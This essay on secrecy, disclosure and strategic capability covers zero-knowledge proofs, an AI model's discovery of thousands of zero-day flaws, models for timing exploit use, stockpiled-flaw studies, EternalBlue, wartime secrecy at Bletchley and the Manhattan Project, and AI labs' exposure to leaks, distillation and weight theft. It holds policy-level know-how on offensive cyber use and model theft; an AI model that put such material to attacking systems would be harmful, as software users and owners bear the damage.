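1. The holder picks a new random number, say 6, squares it and sends the rival the remainder on division by 77, which is 36.
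2. The rival tosses a coin.
3. If it lands heads, the holder reveals the 6, and the rival checks that its square leaves 36.
4. If it lands tails, the holder reveals the random number times the secret, 6 × 10 = 60. The rival checks that 60² leaves the same remainder as 36 × 23. Both leave 58.

Someone who does not know the secret can prepare an answer for heads or tails but not both, so they have a 1/2 chance of passing each round and less than a one-in-a-million chance of passing twenty. The rival learns nothing about the secret because it sees only one of the two answers in each round. It could have written a similar record without the holder's help by choosing each coin toss first and working backwards. If it saw both answers for the same random number, it could divide 60 by 6 and find the secret. A real proof needs a divisor hundreds of digits long, because anyone can find a suitable number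 for 77 by trial.

In principle, the holder can prove in this way any statement that a computer could check from the secret, such as "I know an input that lets an attacker take control of the machine running this program". For a large program, the calculation may take a great deal of computing. The holder can derive the coin tosses from a hash of their own messages and so publish one proof for everybody to check. Researchers have already published an estimate in quantum computing with such a proof.

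A zero-knowledge proof lets the holder of a capability show that it exists without revealing how it works. If Britain had proved to Germany in 1942 that it could read Enigma, Germany could have replaced the machine without learning how Bletchley did it. Likewise, if a proof shows that a named program has a flaw, the program's owners know where to look. The method helps most when the rival needs technical details to respond. It also requires an exact statement, so it doesn't suit a claim like "our model is a year ahead of yours." The holder can support that kind of claim by letting a trusted outsider test the model.

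### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 the American company Anthropic announced a frontier model, Claude Mythos Preview, and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious zero-day vulnerabilities, software flaws unknown to those who could repair them, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Carlini and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, report a test in which models tried to turn known flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks, with some of the browser's normal defences left out. The company's previous model succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181 working attacks.

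Anthropic described a few flaws in detail, mostly ones that developers had already repaired. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Anthropic withheld the details of the rest because more than 99% of the flaws were still unrepaired. For some of these, it posted commitments in the form of 15 SHA-3 hashes of reports and working attacks, including two attacks on web browsers and a way past a smartphone's lock screen. It promised to publish each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw to the software's developers.

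Anthropic later opened a public ledger that lists a hash for each finding and adds detail as the finding moves through disclosure. The ledger's "date committed" comes from the company's own records and can be earlier than the date the hash was computed or listed, so outsiders can rely only on the date a hash became public. AI News Verified's *Anthropic posts a disclosure dashboard for Claude Mythos security findings* (2026) reported that Anthropic had disclosed 1,596 findings in 281 open-source projects by 22 May.

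The first organisations to receive access included Apple, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business, the Linux Foundation and the bank JPMorganChase, along with more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic also discussed the model's offensive and defensive abilities with US officials. In June it extended access to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. SiliconANGLE (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that, despite the restriction, members of an online forum had got into the model in April with the credentials of someone who worked for an outside contractor. Anthropic said it had no indication that the activity had gone beyond the contractor.

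A company that sells AI benefits when people believe it is ahead, so the announcement needed outside support. Some came from the British government's AI Security Institute, which ran its own tests of the model. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* called the model a step up from earlier ones and found a significant improvement in simulated multi-step attacks. This supports the claim that Mythos Preview was unusually capable, but it does not confirm the thousands of unpublished flaws.

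The flaws and the model belong in different places in Green and Long's scheme. To an intelligence agency, each unrepaired flaw would be like CANOPY WING on a smaller scale, useful in an attack until the other side repaired it. Anthropic, by contrast, wanted the developers to repair the flaws, and it hid the details only to stop attackers from exploiting them before that happened.

Anthropic lost much less by disclosing the model's existence, because no patch can remove a model's ability to look for the next flaw. Competitors could respond only by building something as good. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted in June that many other companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. Green and Long would expect the holder of a capability to reveal it if rivals will soon match it but cannot negate it before then. Mahnken's last consideration also favors disclosure,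 since by October Anthropic was offering approved security professionals a successor, Claude Mythos 5.1.

Allison and Herzog's concern about diffusion does apply. Carlini and colleagues wrote that Anthropic had not trained the model specifically to attack software, and that the ability had emerged from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. Competitors could infer that they needed no special method. It is hard to judge how much this hastened their work, since they were already pursuing the same general improvements. One competitor, Google, joined the project as a launch partner and could then try Mythos Preview on its own software.

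## Software flaws that are lost by being used

A zero-day vulnerability works like Ultra on a small scale. An attacker can use software called an exploit to take advantage of the flaw and spy on the victim or damage its systems. This works until the developers learn of the flaw and write a patch, which users install to repair it.

Zero-days are easier to lose than Ultra was. Bletchley could read a German message without touching German equipment, so only what the Allies did next could give the secret away. An exploit has to run on the victim's computer, where investigators may find it and work out which flaw it used. That makes a zero-day a use-and-lose capability, meaning that each use is likely to expose it and so destroy it, though some intruders go unnoticed for months or years.

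### When to use a flaw

*Timing of cyber conflict* (Axelrod and Iliev, 2014) adapts Axelrod's 1979 threshold rule to this problem. Its model describes an attacker's resource, which may combine several flaws, using two probabilities. Stealth (S) is the chance that the resource will still work next year if the holder uses it now, and persistence (P) is the chance if the holder waits. The stakes change each year, and the holder uses the resource whenever the stakes reach a threshold (T).

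Let q be the chance that the stakes reach T in a given year, G(T) the average gain when they do, and w a discount factor, because a gain next year is worth less than the same gain now. The value of the resource is then

V = q[G(T) + wSV] + (1 − q)wPV.

The first term covers the years in which the holder acts, takes the gain and may keep the resource. The second covers the years in which the holder waits. Solving for V gives

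V = qG(T) / [(1 − wP) + qw(P − S)].

Suppose the stakes are equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 6, w is 0.9 and stealth is 0.2, so the holder will probably lose the flaw by using it. The table compares a flaw that others rarely find with one that has an even chance of lasting the year.

| Lowest stakes at which the holder acts | Chance of acting each year | Average gain | Value if persistence is 0.95 | Value if persistence is 0.5 |
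|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3.5 | 4.27 | 4.27 |
| 2 | 5/6 | 4.0 | 4.71 | **4.30** |
| 3 | 2/3 | 4.5 | 5.04 | 4.11 |
| 4 | 1/2 | 5.0 | **5.18** | 3.65 |
| 5 | 1/3 | 5.5 | 4.95 | 2.86 |
| 6 | 1/6 | 6.0 | 3.88 | 1.68 |

The holder of a long-lived flaw should wait for stakes of four, while the holder of a short-lived flaw should act at two. Acting lowers the expected future value by w(P − S)V. For the long-lived flaw this is 0.9 × 0.75 × 5.18, or about 3.5, so a gain of four justifies the risk but a gain of three does not. For the short-lived flaw the loss is only about 1.2. A holder has less reason to save a flaw that other people are likely to find soon.

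Greater stealth lowers the threshold instead. In one of Axelrod and Iliev's tables, where persistence is 0.8, raising stealth from 0.1 to 0.8 lowers the best threshold from three to one, because a holder who expects to keep the flaw after using it has less reason to save it for large stakes. The holder should be more patient when very large stakes are possible but rare. If the six possible stakes were 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, the holder of the long-lived flaw above should use it only at 16 or 32.

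Axelrod and Iliev apply the model to four cases. One is Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged about 1,000 of 5,000 centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. It depended on four zero-days at once. If each independently had a 90% chance of lasting a year, the chance of all four lasting would be only about 66%. The worm's designers hid it well enough to escape detection for 17 months. Low persistence, good stealth and high stakes all favour early use, and the attackers apparently used it early.

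Soon afterwards, Iran's attack on the oil company Saudi Aramco spread to 30,000 workstations, but it had little stealth and Aramco finished cleaning up within four days. The explanation is that Iran saw high stakes in showing that it could respond. Chinese military hackers used their methods constantly when little was at stake, perhaps because they expected to lose them soon anyway or because many targets were too careless to notice.

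In the last case, from 2010, China stopped exporting rare earths while Japan was holding the captain of a Chinese trawler. China controlled 97% of world exports of these materials, which are used in electronics. Japan released the captain within three days, but Japan, the United States and others then invested in production elsewhere. China could probably have kept its power to cut off supplies for years if it had not used it, and Axelrod and Iliev think it should have waited for a more important dispute.

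These cases illustrate the model but are only a weak test of it. Nobody measured stealth or persistence beforehand, and the account of Chinese espionage gives two different estimates, either of which would make the observed behaviour sensible. The rare-earth case at least shows that the model's results can differ from what a government did.

### How long flaws stay secret

Persistence is hard to measure because holders do not publish lists of the flaws they keep. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a 2017 RAND Corporation study by Ablon and Bogart, used rare private data on more than 200 exploits from 2002 to 2016. The flaws stayed out of public view for an average of 6.9 years after their first discovery. Outsiders found about 5.7% of the flaws in a given stockpile within a year. The Intercept (2017) reported that about a quarter of the exploits lasted less than 18 months and another quarter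 lasted a decade or more. Neither the severity of a flaw nor the popularity of the program predicted which flaws would last.

If a flaw has the same chance of disappearing every year, an average life of 6.9 years means a persistence of about 0.87. With the stakes and stealth used above, the best threshold is three. But Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds* quotes a seller of exploits who put the average nearer one year and the maximum at three years. On the same assumption, his average gives a persistence of about 0.37, and the holder should use the flaw immediately. He may have been describing exploits that customers were already using, which would shorten their lives. BASIC's *Zero Days, Millions in damage*, a review by a British research group, called RAND's data set poor. The data came from one private collection, which may not resemble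 a government's.

Researchers at Harvard found a higher rate of rediscovery, which is when a second party independently finds the same flaw. They studied more than 4,300 flaws in the Chrome and Firefox browsers, the Android operating system and OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. According to Naked Security, the first version of their paper found that others rediscovered 15% to 20% within a year. In the revised version, *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) put the overall rate at 12.7%, with 10.8% for Chrome and 21.9% for Android.

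Much of the gap between the two studies probably comes from what they counted. The Harvard study counted flaws that people had reported to developers, in programs that many researchers search, often for a reward. RAND counted flaws that specialists had kept private and thought worth turning into exploits, so they may have been harder to find. More than 60% of the rediscoveries in Chrome and Android came within a month of the original disclosure, which suggests that several people were looking in the same places at the same time. Both studies miss cases where a rival finds a flaw and keeps it secret, which is the most worrying kind of rediscovery for an intelligence agency.

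Herr and colleagues also estimated, in the first version of their paper, that rediscovery of flaws kept by the US government might account for up to a third of the zero-days detected in use each year. That figure depends on an estimate of how many flaws the National Security Agency (NSA) was using, which is secret, so it is best read as an upper limit on a plausible effect. All of these measurements come from a time when people did nearly all the searching for flaws.

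### The American process for keeping or disclosing flaws

A government that keeps a software flaw secret puts its own hospitals, banks and ministries at risk, because they probably use the same software. Britain did not face this risk with Enigma. The United States weighs it in the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, where an "equity" is an agency's interest in the outcome, such as collecting intelligence or protecting government networks.

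The White House published the current charter in November 2017. An agency that learns of a new flaw submits it to the NSA, which acts as secretariat. A review board tries to agree whether to tell the developer. Its members come from the intelligence agencies and the departments of Defense, Justice, State, Homeland Security, Treasury, Energy and Commerce, among others. If they cannot agree, they vote, and an agency that loses can appeal to the National Security Council. Each year the board reconsiders every flaw it has kept secret.

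Under the charter, the board weighs the case for disclosure by considering how widely people use the product, how much harm an attacker could do, how likely others are to find the flaw, and whether users would actually install a patch. For secrecy, it considers how valuable the flaw is for intelligence, police work or military operations, and whether another method would do the same job, which is Green and Long's test of uniqueness again. The board also considers how relations with companies and allies would change if they learned that Washington had known about the flaw.

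The government has published very little about the results. In 2015 the NSA said that it had historically disclosed 91% of the flaws that went through its internal review, but it did not say whether it had used them first. In the first count published under a later reporting law, the government said it had disclosed 39 flaws in 2023, ten of which it had decided to keep in earlier years. It did not say how many it was still keeping, so outsiders cannot tell whether 39 is most of the total or a small part of it.

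Critics also object to the charter's exceptions, which allow agreements with sellers and foreign partners to restrict disclosure. In 2016 the FBI paid for a tool to open the iPhone of one of the San Bernardino attackers without buying the technical details, and then said it knew too little to submit anything for review. An agency can thus keep a flaw out of the process by paying only to use it. Herr argued in CyberScoop that if rediscovery is as common as his study found, agencies should keep fewer flaws or examine each one more strictly.

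### EternalBlue

The best-known failure of a stockpile began with the theft of EternalBlue, an NSA exploit for a flaw in the part of Microsoft Windows that shares files between computers. Former officials told the *Washington Post* that the agency had used it for more than five years and had debated whether the flaw was too dangerous to keep. After the NSA learned that it might have lost control of the exploit, it warned Microsoft, which released a patch on 14 March 2017. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the exploit a month later.

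On 12 May, attackers released WannaCry, a program that used EternalBlue to spread between computers, locked each victim's files and demanded money. It infected more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and disrupted at least a third of the hospital trusts in England. The United States and Britain later blamed North Korea. In June the Russian military used the same exploit in NotPetya, an attack on Ukraine that spread around the world. The White House estimated the damage at about $10 billion.

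EternalBlue was an excellent resource by the standards of Axelrod and Iliev, because it survived years of use and no outsider is known to have reported the flaw in that time. But their formula counts only what the holder gains from a flaw, and omits the harm others can do with it after it is stolen. Suppose a flaw is worth 10 units a year to an agency, and each year there is a 2% chance of a leak that would do 1,000 units of harm to the agency's own side. The expected harm is 20 units a year, twice what the flaw is worth, so the agency should disclose it even though it works perfectly.

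WannaCry did its damage 59 days after the patch for the flaw it exploited came out. A flaw keeps some of its value after the developer learns of it, because each user has to install the repair. Germany could have changed its cipher procedures by order, but nobody could order every owner of a Windows computer to update it.

### What AI did to discovery and repair in 2026

Disclosures of CVEs, the entries in the public catalogue of known software flaws, rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August, according to Google research covered in Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026). Half of the CVEs that Google thought AI had probably found would let an attacker run programs on the victim's machine, compared with 26% of the others. Epoch AI (2026), a research organisation, found that June had more than 3.5 times as many severe CVEs as the record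 month before Claude Mythos Preview was announced. It cautioned in its July update that some of the increase may come from greater interest in hunting for bugs.

As more software flaws are discovered, more should also be rediscovered by others, and there is some direct evidence of this. In Federal News Network's *The AI arms race everyone's ignoring* (2026), a writer from the security company Xint says that its team reproduced Mythos Preview's findings in two well-known open-source projects and found 12 more zero-days in the same code. Xint has a commercial interest in the claim, and its team already knew that there was something to find. Even so, the team reproduced the findings soon after Mythos Preview made them, although the flaws had survived for 16 or 17 years.

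Attackers benefit from the same tools. In May Google reported the first known case of hackers using AI to find and exploit a zero-day. In August a Californian security firm used an OpenAI model to find a serious flaw in PHP, a programming language that runs about 70% of websites. According to Che's *Why the Cyberpocalypse Might Hit China Harder*, the developers worked quietly on a fix until late October, and attacks began before they could announce it. The timing alone doesn't show whether the attackers found the flaw themselves or learned of it from the repair work.

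Repair has been much slower than discovery. ProPublica's *Anthropic's New AI Model Can Identify More Software Bugs Than Ever* describes a recorded Microsoft meeting in May at which managers said that Mythos Preview was finding bugs faster than the company could patch them. In April it had found 90 critical and 141 important bugs in SharePoint, Microsoft's software for sharing documents. Managers treated 31 May as the day when the rest of the world would catch up. Even after a developer releases a patch, users take time to install it. A week after the PHP flaw became public, users in the United States had patched more than a quarter of their exposed services, and users in China about 4%.

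So far attackers have exploited few of the flaws that AI has found. Joos (2026), in *AI finds plenty of security flaws*, reports figures from the security company VulnCheck for the first half of 2026. Attackers had exploited 14 of the 1,061 published flaws that VulnCheck traced to AI, about the same rate as for all flaws. Anthropic's project had produced more than 23,000 findings, of which 126 had become CVEs and one had led to a confirmed attack. But for the flaws that attackers did exploit, the median time from disclosure to the first confirmed attack fell from 120 days to 80.

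The increase is also too large for arrangements built for a few dozen decisions a year. *After the Flood* (Healey and Daniel, 2026) argues that it requires changes to the equities process, which Daniel oversaw as President Obama's cybersecurity coordinator. In June President Trump ordered a clearinghouse for flaws found by AI. *Policy Pulse*, a newsletter on security research, criticized the order (2026) for not explaining how these flaws would reach defenders. The clearinghouse, now called Gold Eagle, has begun passing them to developers through an existing disclosure platform, according to Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*. An official quoted in MeriTalk's *CISA Official* said it was preparing for hundreds of thousands of cases.

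The director of the NSA is a member of the clearinghouse, so an agency that exploits flaws also helps run a body that collects them for repair. Somebody could steal any large list of unrepaired flaws, whether at Gold Eagle or at Microsoft, and use it for attacks, even though its owner means to use it only for defence.

### Whether stockpiles become worthless or replaceable

The cryptographer Matthew Green has argued that companies could use AI to find and patch flaws before anyone exploits them, leaving fewer for governments. Ofonagoro (2026), in *AI Could Shrink the Supply of Exploits Governments Rely On*, notes that this would hurt agencies that buy hacking tools to get past encryption. Stored flaws would be affected most. A stockpile of 100 unused flaws would shrink to about 50 after five years if 87% survived each year, but to about three if only 50% did.

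The counterargument is that a government can replace flaws as fast as it loses them. The Atlantic Council's *Hackers using AI just found a ‘zero-day.’ The spyware industry is watching* predicts that AI will make zero-days much cheaper and quicker for spyware companies to find. One such company, NSO Group, reportedly already kept several exploits in reserve and switched to another when a developer patched one. New software also brings new flaws. Axelrod and Iliev called the pool of flaws "ever renewable" in 2014, after researchers had found more than 400 serious problems in Firefox and 800 in Chrome within three years.

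If flaws are cheap to replace, the threshold for using them falls, even if nobody else finds them any faster. Suppose the holder of the long-lived flaw in the table can buy an equally good one for 1 unit. Losing the original then means a loss of 1 unit instead of 5.18, so the expected loss from using it falls from about 3.5 to 0.9 × 0.75 × 1, or about 0.7. The holder should then use it whatever the stakes. A government whose flaws are going stale would therefore behave like one that can easily find more, and a rival could not tell from a burst of attacks which it was facing.

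Google counted an average of 11 exploited zero-days a month in 2026, up from 8 in 2025. The rise is some evidence against the view that patching has already exhausted the supply, but holders would also use more zero-days if they feared losing them, and better detection could raise the count too.

Repair speed probably matters most. If defenders get a new model first and patch what it finds, a rival who gets an equal model months later will find much less. If the patches take a year, the rival can find the same flaws and use them in the meantime, without needing a stockpile. For now, slow repairs at Microsoft and even slower updates by users make it easier to replace flaws that are lost. A state with a better model than its rivals can let individual flaws go, since it can look for others in code that everybody believes is sound. Its most important secret is how good the model is.

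## How long large organisations keep strategic secrets

Ultra stayed secret from Germany until the end of the war and from most of the British public until 1974. The Soviet Union found out much sooner, because a Soviet agent, John Cairncross, worked at Bletchley Park in 1942 and 1943. Even a newspaper owner, Lord Camrose, had found out by July 1941, according to the diary of one of Winston Churchill's secretaries. How long an organisation keeps a secret therefore depends on whom it is keeping it from. During the war, Britain would have lost its advantage only if a leak had reached Germany or its allies.

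### How Bletchley kept its staff quiet

In January 1945 almost 9,000 people worked at Bletchley and its outstations. Grey's study of Bletchley as an organisation gives a figure of 10,000. They kept the secret despite weak physical security. According to *Security at Bletchley Park* (2022), nobody lit or patrolled the perimeter at night, and attackers in a 1943 Home Guard exercise removed a whole section of fence with a spanner. Staff who had forgotten their passes borrowed colleagues' passes through the fence. Some locked cupboards still opened far enough for a hand to reach the papers inside.

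Henry Hayward, who took charge of security at Bletchley in 1942, lectured each batch of recruits a few days after they arrived. He explained how their work affected military operations, how the secret might be lost, and how to answer ordinary questions from friends and parents. In addition to the Official Secrets Act, the recruits then signed a declaration that repeated his main points.

Hayward gave different lectures to different groups. Messengers and catering staff learned nothing about the purpose of the place, but he warned them not to mention any machinery they saw. Staff were not supposed to discuss their work with other sections unless they had to. From time to time he had censors spend about a week opening all letters entering or leaving the area. They found some careless remarks but no really serious breach.

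Lectures and letter-opening were suited to people who talked too much but were little use against a spy. Cairncross worked in Hut 3, the section that turned decrypts into intelligence reports. He hid decrypts in his trousers, moved them to his bag at the railway station and took them to his Soviet contact in London. They included word-for-word Fish messages, some of which may have helped the Soviet army prepare for the German offensive at Kursk in 1943. Moscow was at first so impressed that it suspected a trap. Russian archives list 5,832 documents from Cairncross between 1941 and 1945, though he worked at Bletchley for only part of that time.

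John Cairncross's spying for the Soviet Union did Britain little harm in the war against Germany, because the Soviets were fighting Germany too and kept his information to themselves. He still put Ultra at risk, since Soviet security was poor and a German spy in Moscow might have learned the secret. British investigators questioned him in 1951 but could not find enough evidence to charge him. He confessed to them in 1964, 21 years after he had left Bletchley. People who keep a secret may not learn for years that a rival knows it. A Bletchley veteran quoted by the publisher Pen & Sword, for example, believed that nobody had broken the silence before the 1970s.

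### The silence after 1945

In July 1945 Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee advised the chiefs of staff that Ultra's existence should "NEVER be disclosed". *Policing the Past* (Aldrich, 2004) gives two reasons for the secrecy. The codebreakers wanted to use the same methods against future enemies. They also feared that Germans would use Ultra as an excuse to say they had not been fairly beaten, as many had said after 1918.

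Captured German records were already spreading, so locking up the British records would not have been enough to protect the secret. A historian who compared the two sides' papers would notice that Allied commanders had often reacted too quickly to have relied on spies. The government therefore told its official historians about Ultra and had them sign an undertaking to conceal it. Officials also screened memoirs. In 1948 Churchill agreed to paraphrase the telegrams in his, because their exact wording might have helped the Soviets break other messages sent on the same day. As late as 1968, Donald McLachlan's book on naval intelligence was published with asterisks where he had been made to delete passages.

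A book published in Poland in 1967 described the breaking of Enigma, but few people abroad noticed. A French account followed in 1973. The story became widely known in English only in 1974, when F. W. Winterbotham, who had supervised the distribution of Ultra during the war, published *The Ultra Secret*. This fits a pattern in Aldrich's history, in which insiders writing their memoirs did more to break down official secrecy than journalists or historians did.

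### The Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, employed about 130,000 people at its peak, and most of them did not know what they were making. Its security officers investigated more than 1,500 cases of loose talk. In March 1944 the *Cleveland Press* printed an article about a "forbidden city" in New Mexico where scientists were doing secret work. Even so, most Americans first heard of the bomb when the government announced the attack on Hiroshima.

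The Soviet government knew about the Manhattan Project years before it was made public. One Soviet physicist had guessed that secret work was under way because American journals had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and spies supplied the details.

| Spy | Position | Material passed on |
|---|---|---|
| Klaus Fuchs | Physicist at Los Alamos, where the bombs were designed | Design of the plutonium bomb; data on separating uranium |
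| Theodore Hall | Physicist at Los Alamos | Design of the plutonium bomb; methods of separating uranium |
| David Greenglass | Machinist at Los Alamos | A part of the bomb's triggering mechanism |
| Alan Nunn May | Physicist in Canada | A tiny sample of enriched uranium; data on a reactor |
| Russell McNutt | Engineer | Plans of a uranium plant at Oak Ridge |

The spies handed over about 10,000 pages. Two of them supplied the plutonium bomb design independently, so the Soviets could be fairly sure it was not an American deception. They copied it for their first bomb, which they tested in August 1949. The design was especially useful because the United States and Britain had bought up most of the world's good uranium ore. Making a simpler uranium bomb from the poor ore left to the Soviets would have been slower and more expensive.

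Historians commonly estimate that spying saved the Soviet atomic bomb programme one or two years. This is hard to check, because the American government published its own account of the Manhattan Project, the Smyth Report, days after Hiroshima. The report left out the bomb designs but revealed which methods of producing fissile material had worked. Soviet scientists would probably have built a bomb within a few years in any case.

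### A formula for leaks

Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, estimated how quickly insiders give a secret away. The aim was to test conspiracy theories, such as the claim that NASA faked the moon landings. In the model, N people know the secret, and each has a small chance p of exposing it in any year, by accident or on purpose. One leak is enough. The chance that the secret is out after t years is then approximately

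L = 1 − exp(−Npt).

(Grimes uses 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ where this version has Np. The two are almost equal when Np is small. Grimes's *Correction* (2016) changes the equations for a group whose size varies, but not for one that stays the same.)

To estimate p, Grimes took three exposed secrets and assumed that each had at least an even chance of coming out by the time it did. PRISM, an NSA internet surveillance programme, stayed secret for six years before Edward Snowden exposed it. Counting the agency's whole staff of 30,000 as insiders gives a p of 4.09 in a million. The Tuskegee study, in which American health officials left Black men with syphilis untreated, gives 4.2 in a million. A scandal over unreliable forensic tests at the FBI gives 245 in a million.

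| People who know | Years | Chance of exposure at 4.09 in a million | Chance of exposure at 245 in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 0.02% | 1% |
| 500 | 1 | 0.2% | 12% |
| 5,000 | 1 | 2% | 71% |
| 10,000 | 6 | 22% | Almost 100% |
| 10,000 | 30 | 71% | Almost 100% |

At the lower rate, a secret shared by 10,000 people has about a 30% chance of lasting 30 years, so Ultra's long survival looks lucky but not astonishing. If only 2,000 of those people knew enough to give it away, the chance rises to 78%. At the higher rate, the formula predicts that Ultra would have come out during the war. Because the two rates give such different results, the formula is better for comparing arrangements than for predicting when a secret will come out.

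The estimates of p are also biased. Grimes studied only secrets that came out, which makes people look less discreet than they are. Counting the whole NSA as insiders has the opposite effect, because many employees would not have known about PRISM. Grimes thinks the second bias is larger, but three cases are too few to tell. Tuskegee is an odd choice, since the doctors published their results in medical journals.

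The model leaves out spies from outside and rivals who work out the secret for themselves. *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, a later paper by Grimes, calls it "memoryless", meaning that each person's risk of leaking the secret is the same every year. But Bletchley's veterans surely had less reason to keep quiet in 1974 than in 1944.

The model counts any leak as complete exposure, which is a more serious problem for strategic secrets. If we apply Grimes's method to Ultra, p depends on which leak we count. If we count Winterbotham's book, 10,000 people kept the secret for 34 years and p is about 2 in a million. If we count Cairncross's leaks to Moscow, perhaps 7,000 people kept it for three years and p is about 33 in a million, which makes the same staff look sixteen times less reliable.

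### Whether AI laboratories could keep such a secret

The people who kept quiet about Ultra and the atomic bomb were mostly fighting a common enemy. They usually knew only their own part of the work, and their employers closely monitored documents. Talking was a crime, and few people had anything to gain by it. An AI laboratory can reproduce some of these conditions, but it is weakest at uniting staff against a common enemy and ensuring that they have little to gain by talking.

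Cairncross and most of the atomic spies acted from political conviction. They did not share their employers' view of who the enemy was, and secrecy lectures were unlikely to change their minds. Staff at an AI company may feel even freer to disagree with their employer, because the country is not at war and the rival is often another company nearby. An employee who thinks a hidden model is dangerous may feel obliged to warn the public.

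AI researchers often move to competing companies, whereas Bletchley's staff could not go and work for the enemy. In the summer of 2025 Meta hired researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic for a new laboratory, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. California, where many of these companies are based, generally does not enforce agreements that forbid people to join a competitor. A company can forbid departing staff to take documents, but they will still remember which experiments failed. Companies also benefit from revealing their progress, because it attracts investors and customers.

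Dividing the work into compartments is easier. A laboratory can limit a new model to a small team, and by Grimes's formula a secret known to 50 people is about a hundred times safer than one known to 5,000. But a hidden model is most valuable when many employees use it for programming and research, and each one learns roughly how good it is. Britain faced a similar choice when deciding whether to give another commander access to Ultra.

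Bletchley sent its waste paper to a mill each week to be pulped, but an AI laboratory has to keep its code, experiment records and internal messages, which can be copied in seconds. Secrets can also get out without an employee betraying the company. In March 2026, about two weeks before Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos, *Fortune* reported that the company had accidentally left a draft announcement of the model in a publicly accessible data store. The later intrusion through a contractor's credentials let outsiders use the model itself.

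The law punishes outright theft. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets about the company's AI chips and data centres. According to the indictment, he pasted material from Google's files into a notes application, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to his own account, which helped him avoid detection. He began in 2022, and Google did not find out until late 2023. An employee who only tells a journalist that an unreleased model exists is more likely to lose their job than go to prison.

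### Learning from a model by asking it questions

A rival can also acquire part of a stronger model's ability without help from anyone inside the laboratory. In a process called distillation, the rival sends the model a large number of questions, collects the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. Developers often distil their own models, but American companies forbid competitors to distil them.

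On 8 September 2026, three American agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling American AI models. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. It says that since late 2024 they have used millions of requests to extract billions of tokens, the short pieces of text that models process. The companies allegedly used resellers to hide their location and spread the requests over many accounts. The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' strategy and think the Chinese government probably knew.

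China rejected the accusations as unfounded and said that many AI companies use distillation. An analyst quoted in The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* also called them still contested. At least one part of the advisory is hard to follow. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models DeepSeek supposedly used between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but those two models came out in August and September 2025, and R1 had come out that January. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, or the dates may be wrong.

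The claim about Moonshot would matter more for how long an AI lead lasts. According to the agencies, the company used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. In July, K3 ranked third in the world on one index of model ability, behind Fable 5 and a model from OpenAI. By September it had fallen to ninth as American companies released newer models. The index does not measure how much of K3's ability came from distillation.

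Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) summarises recommendations that companies look for accounts that run day and night or reach their usage limit as soon as they open. Companies can then give suspected copiers less detailed reasoning, or switch them to a weaker model without telling them. This lets a company mislead a rival through the accounts the rival is using to copy its model, but an honest customer suspected by mistake would get worse answers.

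Distillation requires access to the model, so rivals cannot distil a model that a company uses only internally. If rivals can copy much of what a released model does, a company has a stronger reason to keep its best model to itself, and it then has to rely on its staff and computer security to protect it.

### Stealing weights and learning ideas

A thief who copies a model's weights needs only enough compute to run it. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) identified 38 ways to attack them, from bribing employees to breaking into data centres. It proposed five levels of security, the highest of which should stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states. RAND thought no laboratory could reach that level at the time and that reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies. When Anthropic introduced stricter protections in May 2025, it did not claim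 they would stop the most capable states or sophisticated insiders.

The size of the file helps defenders somewhat. A model made up of a trillion numbers, stored in one byte each, takes up about a terabyte. Copying it over a connection limited to one megabyte a second would take more than 11 days, which gives the owner time to notice. Anthropic's protections included limits of this kind.

Limits on data do not stop a researcher from explaining a new training method over dinner. The listener cannot use the idea immediately, because they still have to train a model, and much of the skill lies in making small adjustments and judging which experiments are worth running. That skill is hard for spies to steal, but researchers take it with them when they change jobs. Stolen weights reveal little about how to build the next model, so they lose value as the owner builds newer models.

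The Soviet bomb shows how an idea can also make up for a shortage of materials. The plutonium design let the Soviet Union avoid the worst effects of its poor uranium ore. Similarly, a method that needs less compute could help a country that cannot buy enough advanced chips. The effectiveness of chip controls would then depend partly on keeping the method secret.

A state that stole the weights would have good reason to keep quiet, as Moscow did about Cairncross. The laboratory would wrongly keep believing it was ahead, and might make plans or threats on that basis.

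## Why victims do not notice that they are compromised

Germany had better warnings about Enigma than most victims of a secret break get. In 1939 it captured Polish papers that included decrypts of German messages and showed that the Polish cipher bureau had paid two mathematics students unusually large salaries. German specialists studied the machine again and found a weakness in how operators sent their message settings. They thought the Poles would have needed a special deciphering machine or a long run on punch-card equipment to exploit it, and Meyer records that they doubted the Poles had done so much work. The Poles had built such a machine. The Germans tightened the procedure, made the wiring more complicated and stopped investigating.

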